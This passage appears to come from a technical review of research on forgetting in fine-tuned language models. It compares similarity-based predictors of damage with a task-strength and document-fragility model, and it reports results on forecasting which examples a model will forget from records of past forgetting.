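The training method also affects the damage, even when the starting geometry is the same. In a separate experiment, Kaplan and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on new facts lowered accuracy on old ones by about 15 points. When they added a penalty for departing from the outputs of an earlier version of the model, accuracy fell by only about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly as many of the new facts. Overlap measured beforehand may still correctly rank the old facts by how much they will be damaged in both cases, but it can't show whether the total loss will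 be serious.

The strongest evidence against geometry as a predictor of damage comes from ordinary fine-tuning. In *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) fine-tuned models separately on 85 tasks and measured the damage to about 140,000 documents like those used in the original training. They tested similarity of wording, similarity of representation and two gradient-based measures as predictors of this damage. In a model with a billion weights, none had a correlation above 0.1 with forgetting.

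A much simpler description worked better. It gives each task a strength and each document a fragility, and multiplies the two to predict the loss, so a document twice as fragile as another would lose twice as much after any task. This accounted for more than half of the variation, so much of the damage depended on which documents were fragile, regardless of what the model was learning. Simple patterns of this kind fit newer models less well. Jin and Ren don't establish what makes a document fragile. Possible causes include little practice and a small margin over rival answers.

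These results don't necessarily contradict CLaRE. An edit changes one fact, whereas a fine-tuning task combines many examples whose effects may be hard to tell apart, and a long document contains many cues. Baser and colleagues also chose pairs that covered a wide range of effects. Unlearning a whole subject, such as dangerous biology, probably falls between editing one fact and fine-tuning on a task, since it uses many documents but they share a topic.

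Jin and Ren instead forecast damage from records of past damage. *What Will My Model Forget?* (2024), an earlier paper, had posed the problem for models that learn to correct one error at a time. In the later work, Jin and Ren measured the loss on 30 examples after fine-tuning on a new task, then used the records of other tasks to predict which of the remaining examples the model would get wrong. On tasks similar to the earlier ones, the predictions had an F1 score of 58.2 out of 100, compared with 6.4 for random guessing. F1 penalizes both missed errors and false alarms.

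But a method that learned from past forgetting which kinds of text were vulnerable to which tasks scored 55.5, only slightly less. Similarity therefore seems useful once a method has learned which similarities matter, even though the fixed measures failed. The forecast from past damage also needs at least a short trial of the update before it can predict the rest.
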